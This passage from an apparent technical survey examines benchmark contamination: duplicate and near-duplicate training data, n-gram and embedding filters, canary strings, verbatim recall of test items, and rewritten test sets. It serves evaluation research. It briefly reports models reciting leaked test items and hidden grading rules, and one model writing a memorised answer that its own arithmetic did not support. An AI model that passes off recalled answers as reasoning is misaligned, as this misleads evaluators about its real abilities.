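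Training on near neighbours can also help a model predict a particular text. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated an experiment from *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023). For each test passage, they retrieved the 20 nearest passages from a large corpus and briefly trained the model on them. On code, the model's prediction error, measured in bits per byte, fell to 51% of its original value. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts exact wording, so shared boilerplate and near-copies can lower the error without making the model better at solving problems.

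These results indicate that similar material, not only duplicates, can raise scores when there is enough of it and it exercises the skills in the test. But a training item can rank high in embedding similarity without helping, as the fall on ZebraLogic illustrates.

### Fine-tuning with a realistic number of duplicates

The experiments on halves of a benchmark used a far higher concentration of duplicates than a real training set would contain. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on MuSR at the rate they had estimated for MBPP, which was 4 duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples.

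They started with 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. In the contaminated version, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. A third version used four exact copies of each mystery instead. They trained three base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, for ten passes (epochs) through each version. The table gives accuracy on the unseen half after the tenth epoch.

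| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | With exact duplicates | With semantic duplicates | Semantic minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

The gains from semantic duplicates are statistically significant for all three models (p = 0.037 for Olmo 3, p < 0.001 for Qwen3 and p = 0.009 for Qwen3.5). None of the differences between semantic and exact duplicates on unseen items is significant at this point.

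The Olmo 3 result is the weakest. After five epochs, the model trained on clean data was slightly ahead, with 57.4% against 56.5%. Its accuracy then fell to 51.0%, and that drop accounts for more than half of the final gap. The contaminated model's final score is only 5 points higher than the clean model's score at epoch 5. The significance tests compare scores item by item, so they don't measure how much the results would vary across repeated training runs. The two Qwen models give better evidence, because their clean versions improved between epochs 5 and 10 and still finished well behind.

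Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. All three models started close to that level, and Olmo 3 was still close to it after ten epochs on clean data. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning how to approach these mysteries at all. A model that already knows how to solve them might benefit less from the same duplicates.

The amount of duplication is realistic for each item but less clearly so for the benchmark as a whole. Duplicating 125 mysteries at once made 5% of the fine-tuning data MuSR-like, and over ten epochs the model trained on 40 duplicates of each seen mystery. Accidental contamination at the MBPP rate seems unlikely for a benchmark as unusual as MuSR. The experiment had no version that replaced the duplicates with near neighbours, so it can't help separate the effect of duplication from that of similarity.

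### How much of the gain reaches other items

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the seen half by 16.9 points for Olmo 3, 13.2 for Qwen3 and 15.3 for Qwen3.5, compared with clean training. The gains on the unseen half were two thirds to three quarters as large, so most of the benefit was not specific to the items that had duplicates.

This creates a problem for audits that remove contaminated test items and recalculate the score, as the developers of IronLLM did. Suppose an auditor correctly identifies every duplicate used to train the contaminated Qwen3.5 model:

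- Score on the whole benchmark: (77.6 + 74.7) / 2 = 76.2%
- Score without the contaminated half: 74.7%
- Score of the model trained on clean data, whole benchmark: (62.3 + 63.3) / 2 = 62.8%

The audit would find an inflation of 1.5 points, although the duplicates had raised the score by more than 13.

Exact copies have a larger effect on the copied items themselves. With exact duplicates, Qwen3.5 reached 100% on the seen half and 75.0% on the unseen half. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models on the original wording of 100 benchmark items. Compared with unleaked control items, accuracy rose by 25 points more on these items and by 19 points more on paraphrases of them that the models had never seen, so most of the item-specific gain did not depend on the exact wording. These figures exclude any improvement shared by leaked and unleaked items.

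### Consequences for filters

A filter that removes only duplicates can prevent a model from learning particular test items, but not from generalizing shallowly. If the unseen half of MuSR were the entire test set, a perfect duplicate filter would remove nothing from the fine-tuning data, because every duplicate there is of an item in the other half. The score would still rise from 66% to between 86% and 88%.

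Whether this counts as contamination depends on the definition. Palavalli and colleagues would probably describe it as prior task understanding, since the training data contains no answers to the items in that test set. The score could be a fair measure of how well a model solves MuSR mysteries after practising on them, but it would be misleading as evidence of how well the model reasons about unfamiliar problems.

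A filter that removes everything near the test could also remove some of this useful practice material. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) tested such a filter on phi-1, a small programming model. The model's developers removed fine-tuning exercises that resembled HumanEval problems in both embedding distance and code structure, then retrained it. At the loosest setting, they removed 354,000 of 879,500 exercises, and accuracy on HumanEval fell from 50.6% to 45.1%.

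The retrained model solved nine fewer of the 164 problems, and eight of those nine were among the 116 with a close match in the original data. The deleted exercises may have served as duplicates of the test problems, as ordinary practice, or as both. Retraining after deleting the same number of exercises at random would show how much of the loss came from having less data.

The score after filtering is easier to interpret than the drop. The retrained model still outperformed StarCoder, a much larger programming model that scored 41.5%, so the removed exercises can't explain all of phi-1's advantage. But the remaining exercises were short Python tasks, much like those in HumanEval. The result is therefore evidence that phi-1 didn't depend on close matches, but much weaker evidence that it could solve an unfamiliar kind of programming problem.

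The developers also found that, before filtering, phi-1 solved 59.5% of the problems with a close match and 29.2% of the others. StarCoder also did better on the problems with a close match, scoring 45.7% compared with 31.2% on the others, so contamination isn't the only explanation for phi-1's gap. Problems that resemble many training exercises may simply be more common and easier. Retraining avoids this confusion because it compares performance on the same problems before and after filtering.

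The right filter therefore depends on what developers want to show. To show that a model has not learned the answers to specific test items, they can remove confirmed duplicates and keep other useful material. To show that it can handle a new type of problem, they also need to remove all other examples of that type. An embedding threshold will remove these examples only if embedding distance reflects what makes the problems alike, and developers would have to check this by examining the examples that remain.

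## N-gram overlap

The most common decontamination filters compare wording instead of embeddings. An n-gram filter takes every run of n consecutive words or tokens in a test item and searches the training data for the same runs. An item of L words contains L − n + 1 such runs. The candle problem has 18 words, counting each number as a word, so it contains eleven 8-grams and six 13-grams.

A small edit can stop many n-grams from matching. If a website copies the candle problem but replaces "each" with "apiece", none of the six 13-grams match, because all of them contain the changed word. Three 8-grams still match, and together they cover the last ten words.

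Rewording a whole problem usually leaves even less matching text. In the duck-egg problem that Yang and colleagues had rephrased, the longest phrases the two versions share are "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", each four words long. An 8-gram or 13-gram filter finds no match. A 4-gram filter would find both phrases, but it would also flag any unrelated web page containing "at the farmers' market".

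### Rules in use

GPT-3's developers counted any shared 13-gram as contamination, and GPT-4's developers counted any shared string of 50 characters. The duck problem and its rephrased version share at most about 25 consecutive characters, so neither rule would flag the rephrased version.

No single n suits every benchmark. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out that an 8-gram rule is impractical for test items with fewer than eight words. Rules based on how much of an item matches also need a threshold, as embedding filters do. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), a threshold of 20% of tokens might flag many clean items, while 80% might miss contaminated ones.

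*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes such a rule for the fine-tuning data of a family of open language models. A test token counts as matched if it lies in an 8-gram that also appears in the training prompt. If one training prompt matches more than 50% of a test item's tokens, the two count as overlapping. The candle problem with "apiece" would just qualify, with 10 of 18 words matched. The developers treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any benchmark's items. They dropped the whole dataset or, in some cases, only the matching examples. They removed 11.3% of the examples in NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset.

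Olmo 3's developers use a program called decon, which gives more weight to rare n-grams. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The program divides each benchmark item into a question and, where they exist, an answer and a passage to read. It builds an index showing which items contain each n-gram.
2. It samples n-grams from a training document and looks them up in the index. Most lookups find nothing.
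3. When a lookup succeeds, the program reads outwards in both directions and records which further n-grams match each item. It drops an item after 11 misses, so a few changed words don't end the comparison. It doesn't start from extremely common n-grams, which rarely lead to real contamination.
4. It calculates the weighted share of the question's n-grams that the document contains.
5. If the question matches well enough, the program checks for the answer and passage nearby. The question normally counts for 70% of the combined score, the answer for 20% and the passage for 10%. Short questions count for less.
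6. It lowers the scores of short items, unless they match perfectly, and flags the document if the result reaches a threshold.

The weighted share in step 4 is:

O = (sum of idf(x) over the question's n-grams found in the document) / (sum of idf(x) over all the question's n-grams)

Here idf stands for inverse document frequency, a weight that is higher for n-grams found in fewer texts. A common version is log₂(N/k), where k of N texts contain the n-gram. Suppose there are 1,024 benchmark questions, and one of them has ten n-grams. Four come from a standard instruction that appears in 512 questions, so each has a weight of log₂ 2 = 1. The other six appear only in this question, so each has a weight of log₂ 1,024 = 10. The total weight is 64. A document that shares only the instruction contains 40% of the question's n-grams but scores 4/64, or 6%, while one that shares only the six rare n-grams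 scores 60/64, or 94%.

N-gram rules were still standard in 2026. *MiST* (2026), on models for cybersecurity, and *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), on synthetic textbooks, flag any text that shares a single 13-gram with a benchmark. *Tmax* (2026) uses the same test to measure overlap between training tasks and benchmark tasks. *MeditronFO* (2026), on medical models, uses shared 8-grams to find candidates, then aligns the two texts to discard incidental matches. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) confirms a match automatically only if the whole problem statement is identical and long enough to be distinctive.

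Other developers have adopted Olmo 3's program. *K2-Horizon* (2026) raises n from the default of 5 to 8 and sets the threshold at 0.85. *Jais 3* (2026), on Arabic models, also uses 8-grams but keeps the default threshold of 0.8. Before matching, it merges variant Arabic spellings, which would otherwise prevent matches.

A few reports also compare meaning. *TrajLong* (2026) combines n-grams with semantic matching, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines n-grams with embeddings and an LLM judge. Semantic checks were rare in earlier releases. When Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the documentation of nine well-known models, only Gemini 2.5's mentioned one, and it gave no details.

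### How many duplicates the filters miss

On rephrased and translated test items, a 10-gram rule scored an F1 of 0 in all three MMLU subjects and on HumanEval. This was almost inevitable, because Yang and colleagues had each item reworded again if a detector still flagged it. The result is good evidence that rewording can defeat the rule, but it doesn't measure how many naturally occurring duplicates the rule misses.

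Spiesberger and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They ran published filters on the semantic duplicates that LLM judges had confirmed in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives the share of duplicate pairs that each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rule (50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 rule (13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
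| Claude Opus 4.5 procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods combined, including others not listed | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Comparing wording cannot detect many of these pairs, since 63% of the CodeForces pairs are different problems that need the same algorithm. But the filters also missed easier cases. Of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs, about 176 are nearly word for word. All the methods together caught 125 pairs, so at least 51 near-copies got past every filter.

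The comparison is somewhat unfair to n-grams, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data and removed any duplicates they caught before the search began. This probably matters most for MBPP, which is in Olmo 3's own evaluation suite. The figure for the Olmo 3 procedure may also be too low. Spiesberger and colleagues list its n as 13, while *K2-Horizon* gives the program's default as 5. If the developers used the default, a reproduction that requires an initial 13-gram match would miss duplicates that the real filter catches.

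A clean result from an n-gram filter is therefore weak evidence against soft contamination. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) found only 17 contaminated documents among 159.6 million and concluded that its benchmark scores are trustworthy. But a language model wrote the corpus, and language models can easily restate benchmark problems in new words. *Beyond Rephrasing* acknowledges that its 13-gram check "does not rule out paraphrased leakage".

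### False alarms from shared phrases

Multiple-choice tests often reuse the same answer options. For example, two MMLU algebra questions each present a pair of statements about groups and offer the choices "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Counting the option letters, these choices form a run of 12 words, so the two questions share three 10-grams even though they are different. A 13-gram rule would not flag this pair, but it would also miss more edited copies.

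If the 10-gram rule found all 100 exact copies in Yang and colleagues' test, its F1 of 0.926 in algebra implies 16 false alarms on 100 random pairs, and its F1 of 0.816 in US history implies 45. The English embedding model, with a threshold of 0.5, raised only two in algebra and four in US history. N-gram matching can therefore be less precise than embedding distance, at least when one short match is enough to flag a pair.

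Real data produces similar errors. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) used 8-grams to find short overlaps in 405 pairs of training and benchmark tasks. It combined these with other close matches in wording and reviewed 190 candidate pairs, none of which was contaminated. *QVAC Genesis III* inspected 190 matches to SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages, and found that all were false alarms. A document can quote the same source as a test item without containing the question.

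Developers can reduce these errors by ignoring common phrases. The filter in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), for instance, has a list of 13-grams that don't count as evidence of contamination. Olmo 3's weighting has a similar effect without a fixed list.

### The Tülu 3 comparison and changed numbers

Lambert and colleagues tried full-text matching, n-grams and embeddings, and found n-grams the most useful. They had difficulty using embeddings to distinguish paraphrases from texts that were only similar in topic or style. N-grams also caught trivial variants, such as a math problem with only the numbers changed.

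This is practical experience from a team that had to clean many datasets, but the report gives no error rates for the three methods and doesn't describe using an LLM judge to sort the embedding matches. A later search of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data did use an LLM judge and confirmed matches for almost half of HumanEval's tasks, even though Lambert and colleagues' filter had already removed 3.5% of one coding dataset because it overlapped with HumanEval.

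N-gram matching is more likely to catch a problem with changed numbers when there are long runs of unchanged words between the numbers. If the candle problem is changed to have 6 boxes of 15 candles, with Mira giving 4 away, the longest run of unchanged words is the last seven, so an 8-gram filter misses it. A longer problem with at least eight unchanged words between some of its numbers would be easier to catch.

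A pair from GSM8K is even harder to detect by n-gram overlap. Both problems ask for the sum of two people's ages, but the names and numbers differ and one sentence has moved. They share a single 8-gram, "What is the sum of the ages of", which covers 8 of the test item's 40 words, or 20%. The Tülu 3 rule requires 50%. An embedding search is more likely to find the pair, but also more likely to return other problems about ages.

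Researchers disagree about whether to remove these variants. Lambert and colleagues treat them as contamination, while Xin counts it as a mistake to remove a variant whose answer has changed. The choice affects a lot of data. In Xin's mathematics collections, an embedding filter with a threshold of 0.80 removes over twelve times as many items as a procedure that uses an LLM judge.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* found that embeddings detected altered benchmark tasks better than n-gram overlap did. The test set contained 4,361 altered versions of tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and 731 tasks from a different software benchmark as non-duplicates. The alterations included typing errors, cuts, paraphrases and translations. At thresholds that raised no false alarms, n-grams found 26.3% of the altered tasks, embeddings 61.2% and an LLM judge 87.5%.

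The absence of false alarms probably depends on which non-duplicates were chosen. The embedding threshold was 0.85, with the same small Qwen3 model that Xin used. On Xin's mathematics data, where the non-duplicates were already close matches, a rule with the same model and threshold was right only 28% of the time. Lambert and colleagues had a task more like Xin's, which may explain why they found embeddings less useful.

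### Choosing the first filter

| | N-gram overlap | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Looking up n-grams in an index | Running a neural network over all the training text |
| Evidence for a match | The shared words | A similarity score |
| Typical misses | Rewordings, translations, edited copies of short items | Test items inside long texts, the same problem in very different terms |
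| Typical false alarms | Answer options, standard instructions, quoted sources | Different problems on the same topic or from the same template |

Checking pretraining data takes less computation with n-grams than with embeddings. A simple comparison of M training items with N test items takes M × N steps under either method, but an index lets an n-gram filter check a document against every benchmark at once. *K2-Horizon* scanned all its training data for overlap with 208 benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and at the speed of their search, embedding all of it would take about 200 days.

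N-gram overlap is also better than embedding distance at finding a copied problem in the middle of a long web page, because the surrounding text changes the embedding but not the matching words. When a developer has to justify an accusation of leakage, a long shared passage is much stronger evidence than a cosine similarity of 0.85, because readers can examine the passage and judge whether it is a copied question or a standard phrase.

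Embeddings are a better first filter than n-gram overlap for smaller fine-tuning datasets, especially those with synthetic or translated material, where rewording is likely. The compute needed is manageable at that size, but a judge still has to check the matches.

When resources allow, developers can use both methods to select candidates. For each benchmark question, the *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* procedure takes the 20 training samples with the highest combined score, plus the top two on each measure separately. It sends those above a minimum similarity to an LLM judge. The judge rated about 3% of the pairs as severely contaminated, and the developers removed 20,671 samples, around 0.09% of the data.

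Some of these samples were Terminal-Bench tasks copied almost word for word, with different file paths and added setup instructions. Others were MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese, which share almost no n-grams with the originals. Duplicates that both measures rank too low still go undetected.

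## Canary strings and verbatim recall of test items

Embedding and n-gram searches require the training data, which many developers keep secret. Outsiders who can only query the model can instead ask it for the canary string, a marker that the benchmark's creators put in their files, or check whether it can write out the test items.

### Two uses of a canary string

Canaries began as a way to measure memorization. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) compares how strongly language models memorize a random sequence of words placed in their training text. Benchmark authors later adopted the idea. The best-known benchmark canary, from BIG-bench (a collection of language tasks published in 2022), is a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. The chance of guessing it is below 1 in 10³⁶.

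Developers can filter out documents containing the canary string without knowing the benchmark's questions. If a model produces the string without searching the web, outsiders can infer that its training data almost certainly included at least one document containing it.

Sharing a canary string across benchmarks makes filtering easier but may make the string less useful for detection. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a blog post by Alice Blair, many later benchmarks include BIG-bench's string in their own canaries so that existing filters will remove them too. But when a model produces the shared string, an outsider can't tell which benchmark it came from. Authors can avoid this by adding a second string unique to their benchmark.

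Many benchmarks have no canary. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU as widely used examples. Filtering also depends on the developer's cooperation. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) suggests publishing test data in a password-protected archive, with the password beside it. Automatic crawlers then collect only unreadable text, whether or not the developer filters it. This protection ends once somebody reposts the questions in plain text.

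### Models that have produced the BIG-bench string

Blair's post lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have produced the canary string. The last two were released in November 2025. The other information available about the training data differs from model to model.

OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had entered GPT-4's training data, and Jacovi and colleagues note that this ruled out using the benchmark to evaluate the model.

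The evidence about Gemini 3 Pro is less clear. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Blair reports that the model reliably produces the canary string and infers that Google probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data. Dave Orr of Google replied that the company filters training data for the content of benchmark questions rather than for the canary string. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* points out that the string also appears in blog posts such as Blair's, so Gemini could have learned it from pages that contain no test items.

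Blair objects that content filters only cover benchmarks that the developer thought to include. They may also miss a forum discussion of an answer or a record of a model working through a problem. But they can catch a question that was copied without its canary, so a developer has good reason to use both filters and canaries.

Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, even though Anthropic reports in the model's system card that it dropped documents containing that string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. Some document containing the string probably got past the filter, perhaps because of unusual formatting, but nobody has published how it happened.

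### What a canary test can show

If a model produces a benchmark's canary string, that is strong evidence that its training data included a document containing the string. It is weaker evidence that the data included the benchmark's items, and it becomes weaker the more often people quote the canary elsewhere.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, puts the same canary string in its public repository and on every item of an unpublished part of the test. If a model's developers never had access to the repository, a model that reproduces the string could have learned it only from leaked private items. However, it is hard to establish that developers never had access to a public repository, and a separate string for the private items would make this unnecessary.

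The benchmark also accepts near matches, since a model may reproduce a memorized string with a wrong character. But only the last six of the canary's 28 characters look random. A model that guessed the first 22 from the benchmark's name would have a character similarity of 22/28, or about 0.79, so the threshold for a near match has to be well above that.

If a model fails to produce a canary, this says little about contamination, for several reasons:

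- Copies of a benchmark often lose the string. TensorFlow's catalogue describes a redistributed version of BIG-bench that stores each example in separate fields, such as its input and target answers. Anyone who exports only those fields leaves the canary behind.
- A model can train on a text without memorizing it. *Excess Separability* cites a detector that reads a model's internal activations. Given one seen and one unseen item, it identified the seen one 54.0% of the time when the model had seen it once and 51.9% when it had seen it twice. Guessing would give 50%.
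- The prompt may not bring the string out. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) prompts models with the exact text that preceded a passage in training, which an outsider may not know. In an informal test, Llama 3.1 405B produced the BIG-bench string only after the user insisted that it might know it.

Even a perfect canary test would miss paraphrases, because someone who rewrites a question, by hand or with a model, has no reason to copy the canary. A developer could remove every document containing a canary and still train on thousands of semantic duplicates like those in Olmo 3's data.

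### Recall of answers and passages

Recall of the test items themselves is more direct evidence of contamination. Anthropic noticed one case while testing Claude Opus 4.5 on AIME, a mathematics competition. The model reached the fraction 27,903/32,768 and had to add the numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which is the correct answer to the problem.

This transcript alone isn't conclusive, because the model could have worked out the answer without writing the steps. Two lines earlier, it had the right numerator, 27,904, which gives a fraction that reduces to 109/128 and an answer of 237. But when Anthropic searched the training data, it found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers that its filters had missed. Anthropic now asks benchmark authors to attach canaries to their tests, and users to attach them to model responses.

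Another approach is to give a model the first half of a passage and check whether it completes the rest word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether such a completion shows that the passage was in the training data. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete from the first 25 tokens, deleted all exact copies from its training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also filtered out partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

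Many of the remaining completions came from near-copies or shorter overlapping passages. A contamination check should still flag these, because a near-copy of a test item is also contamination. Others were predictable text, such as counting sequences, which a model can continue without having seen them. A completion test is therefore convincing only for passages that are hard to predict from their first half.

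### The benchleaking study

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to 20 benchmarks and four public base models. In this test, no part of the target item appears in the prompt.

1. They gave the model a few solved examples, such as three for HumanEval or five for OpenBookQA (a set of elementary science questions), followed by one test question.
2. They turned off the signals that normally end an answer, so the model kept writing up to a length limit.
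3. They compared the extra text with the rest of the test set, leaving out every item in the prompt.
4. They counted an item as leaked only if the model had written the whole question, any answer options or passage, and the reference answer. Differences in capitals and spacing didn't matter, but paraphrases didn't count.

The table gives the percentage of each test set that the models wrote out in full.

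| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 |

Coincidence is very unlikely to explain the highest figures. After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in their original order and reproduced the misspelling "examble". In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote were complete matches, again in test order. The order suggests that ERNIE trained on a copy of the test file, not just on scattered pages that quoted some of the questions.

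### How the count could be too high or too low

WinoGrande is the clearest source of overcounting. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can construct the other. All four models matched a similar share of the items. Qin and colleagues do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage.

DROP, a reading test, may have a milder form of the same problem. Several of its questions share a passage, so a model could copy the passage from the prompt and, by chance, write another of the test's simple questions about it. The four models matched between 1.9% and 3.3% of DROP.

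HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, and MBPP+ reuses MBPP problems. Leakage in both benchmarks of either pair is therefore not independent evidence.

Strict matching can undercount recalled items. On HumanEval+, ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the questions but matched the reference solution for only 6.1%, partly because reference solutions can differ between versions of the dataset. Qin and colleagues stress that a zero result does not prove that the training data is clean.

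### The effect on rankings

To estimate how much the leaked items contribute to a score, the researchers marked them all wrong and recalculated it, calling the result the Anti-Hack score. The last row below comes from their published figures and excludes the leaked items instead of marking them wrong.

| Average over 20 benchmarks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
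| Original score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Anti-Hack score | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |
| Leaked items left out | about 78 | about 80 | about 80 | about 84 |

ERNIE falls from first to last on the Anti-Hack score but stays first when the leaked items are left out. This drop therefore depends on assuming that a model could not have solved any item it can recite.

That assumption is too harsh. Under it, ERNIE's OpenBookQA score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, even though the other three models scored between 88% and 96% without reciting any items. The Anti-Hack average also counts the WinoGrande matches as leaks, which account for over a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3.

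Removing the leaked items probably still leaves the score too high. Some of the remaining items may also have been in the training data, and training on the leaked items may have improved performance on the rest. In the MuSR experiments, most of the benefit of training on duplicates extended to items that had no duplicates.

The gap between ERNIE's accuracy on leaked questions and on the others varies by benchmark. Calculated from the published figures, its accuracy on GPQA is 76% on leaked questions and 50% on the others. The lower figure is close to the other models' overall scores of 48% to 51%. The gap is smaller on GSM8K, at about 92% versus 86%, and on OpenBookQA, at 99% versus 97%. Recall probably raised the GPQA score substantially, unless the leaked questions were also easier. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE could probably have answered most of the questions without recall.

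### Recall of hidden test rules

A model can also recall the rules used to grade its work. Following Schaeffer and Räuker's method, Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. The model listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks.

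An LLM judge found such unstated rules in 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and six of 66 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the models were working normally and had not been asked to list instructions, the counts were nine of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and one of 63 for K3.

This is weaker evidence than word-for-word recitation. Vocal ranges are fairly standard in choral writing, so a knowledgeable model might guess them, and the judge could mistake a sensible guess for recall. The increase from one version to the next is more suspicious, though a more capable model might also make better guesses.

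### Comparison with embedding search

An embedding search can find a duplicate in the training data even if the model learned nothing from it, while a recall test shows what the model retained, even when its developer has published nothing about the data. The continuation method requires a model that will keep writing plain text past its answer, which many commercial chat services don't allow.

Verbatim recall of a long passage from a test item is much stronger evidence of leakage than a near neighbour in embedding space. Two chest X-rays can have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and show different patients, but a model is very unlikely to reproduce a test question, its options and a spelling mistake by chance. Verbatim recall is also far better evidence than a canary string, because it identifies the affected items.

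Recall tests are much worse at ruling out soft contamination. A model that trained on the baker problem may have learned how to solve the candle problem without seeing its text, so it would pass both a canary test and a continuation test. An embedding search might find the baker problem if the training data were available. Without the data, an outsider would have to look for indirect signs, such as a drop in accuracy on new items.

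## Rewritten and freshly written test items

If a model scores well only because it trained on a benchmark's items, its score should fall on versions it has not seen. Outsiders can check this without access to the training data. They can reword each item and keep its answer, change its numbers or conditions so that the answer changes, or write a new test to match the old one. The candle problem, with its answer of 75, could become any of these:

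| Change | New item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Mira packs 12 candles into each of 7 boxes, then gives away 9. How many does she still have?" | 75 |
| New numbers | "Mira fills 6 boxes with 15 candles each and gives 4 candles away. How many candles are left?" | 86 |
| New condition | "Mira fills 7 boxes with 12 candles each and gives away 9 candles from each box. How many are left?" | 21 |
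| New problem | "Omar's book has 120 pages. He reads 14 pages a day for 6 days. How many pages are left?" | 36 |

A model that had memorized the answer 75 might still recognize the paraphrase and get it right, but it would fail the other three.

### What a drop can mean

Suppose a fraction q of the original items has duplicates in the training data. The model solves a share a of those items and a share u of the others. If the new test is harder and this lowers the score by h, then:

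- original score = q × a + (1 − q) × u
- new score = u − h
- drop = q × (a − u) + h

In this invented example, the model would score 60% on the original test if nothing had leaked. In the three cases with a leak, 20% of the items have duplicates.

| Case | Original score | New score | Drop | True inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak: the model solves 95% of leaked items and 60% of the others | 67 | 60 | 7 | 7 |
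| No leak, but the new test is 7 points harder | 60 | 53 | 7 | 0 |
| Leak: the model solves 95% of leaked items and 70% of the others | 75 | 70 | 5 | 15 |
| Leak: the model solves 70% of all items | 70 | 70 | 0 | 10 |

The drop equals the inflation only in the first case. In the second, a harder test makes a clean model look contaminated. In the last two, training on duplicates has also raised accuracy on items without duplicates, so the new score is inflated too. The last case is realistic, because in the MuSR experiments training on duplicates helped about as much on unseen items as on seen ones.

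### Paraphrases with the same answer

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for differences in difficulty by comparing each model with others:

1. GPT-4 Turbo rewords the benchmark's items.
2. Twenty reference models take both versions, and the researchers fit a curve that predicts a model's original score from its score on the reworded items.
3. They test the suspect model on both versions. The amount by which its original score exceeds the prediction is the estimated contamination.

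In their example, a model scores 60% on the new version. The curve predicts 37% on the original, but the model scores 72%, so the estimated effect of contamination is 35 points. The correction works only if the reference models are fairly uncontaminated, because contamination they all share would shift the curve.

The researchers tested the method on 61 models they had deliberately contaminated. It detected 89% of the 46 models trained on the original wording when it used paraphrases. It detected 98% of all 61, including those trained on reworded items, when it used new items written by GPT-4 Turbo in the style of the benchmark. Among the models trained on GSM8K and caught by the paraphrase test, the estimated effect was on average 2.28 times as large with new items as with paraphrases. Much of what these models had learned from the leaked items evidently also helped them on paraphrases.

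The reference models showed the same pattern. None scored significantly lower than expected on paraphrases, but new items revealed five scores inflated by an estimated 3 to 8 points. For example, Mistral 7B's GSM8K score was about 8 points higher than expected. A model that passes a paraphrase test may therefore still have an inflated score.

ConStat's estimates closely matched the measured effects (r² = 0.94), but the researchers defined the true effect as the gap between a model's scores on the half of the benchmark it was trained on and the other half. This excludes any gain shared by both halves, so the validation can't show whether the method detects shallow generalization.

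Developers also use rewriting to repair a contaminated benchmark. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of doing this, including synonyms, translation, extra answer options and new questions based on the old ones. They fine-tuned ten models on five benchmarks and compared answers item by item, using two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of items on which a clean model gets the same result (right or wrong) before and after the rewrite.
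- Resistance is the share of rewritten items on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original benchmark.

If a clean model solves two of five rewritten items, and after contamination solves those two and two more, resistance is 3/5 because three of the five results are unchanged. No method had significantly higher resistance on all five benchmarks than leaving them unchanged, and none did well on both measures. Low resistance could mean that the models recognized the rewritten items, but training on the benchmark could also have made them better at that kind of question, and no rewording would remove that improvement.

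### Changed numbers and conditions

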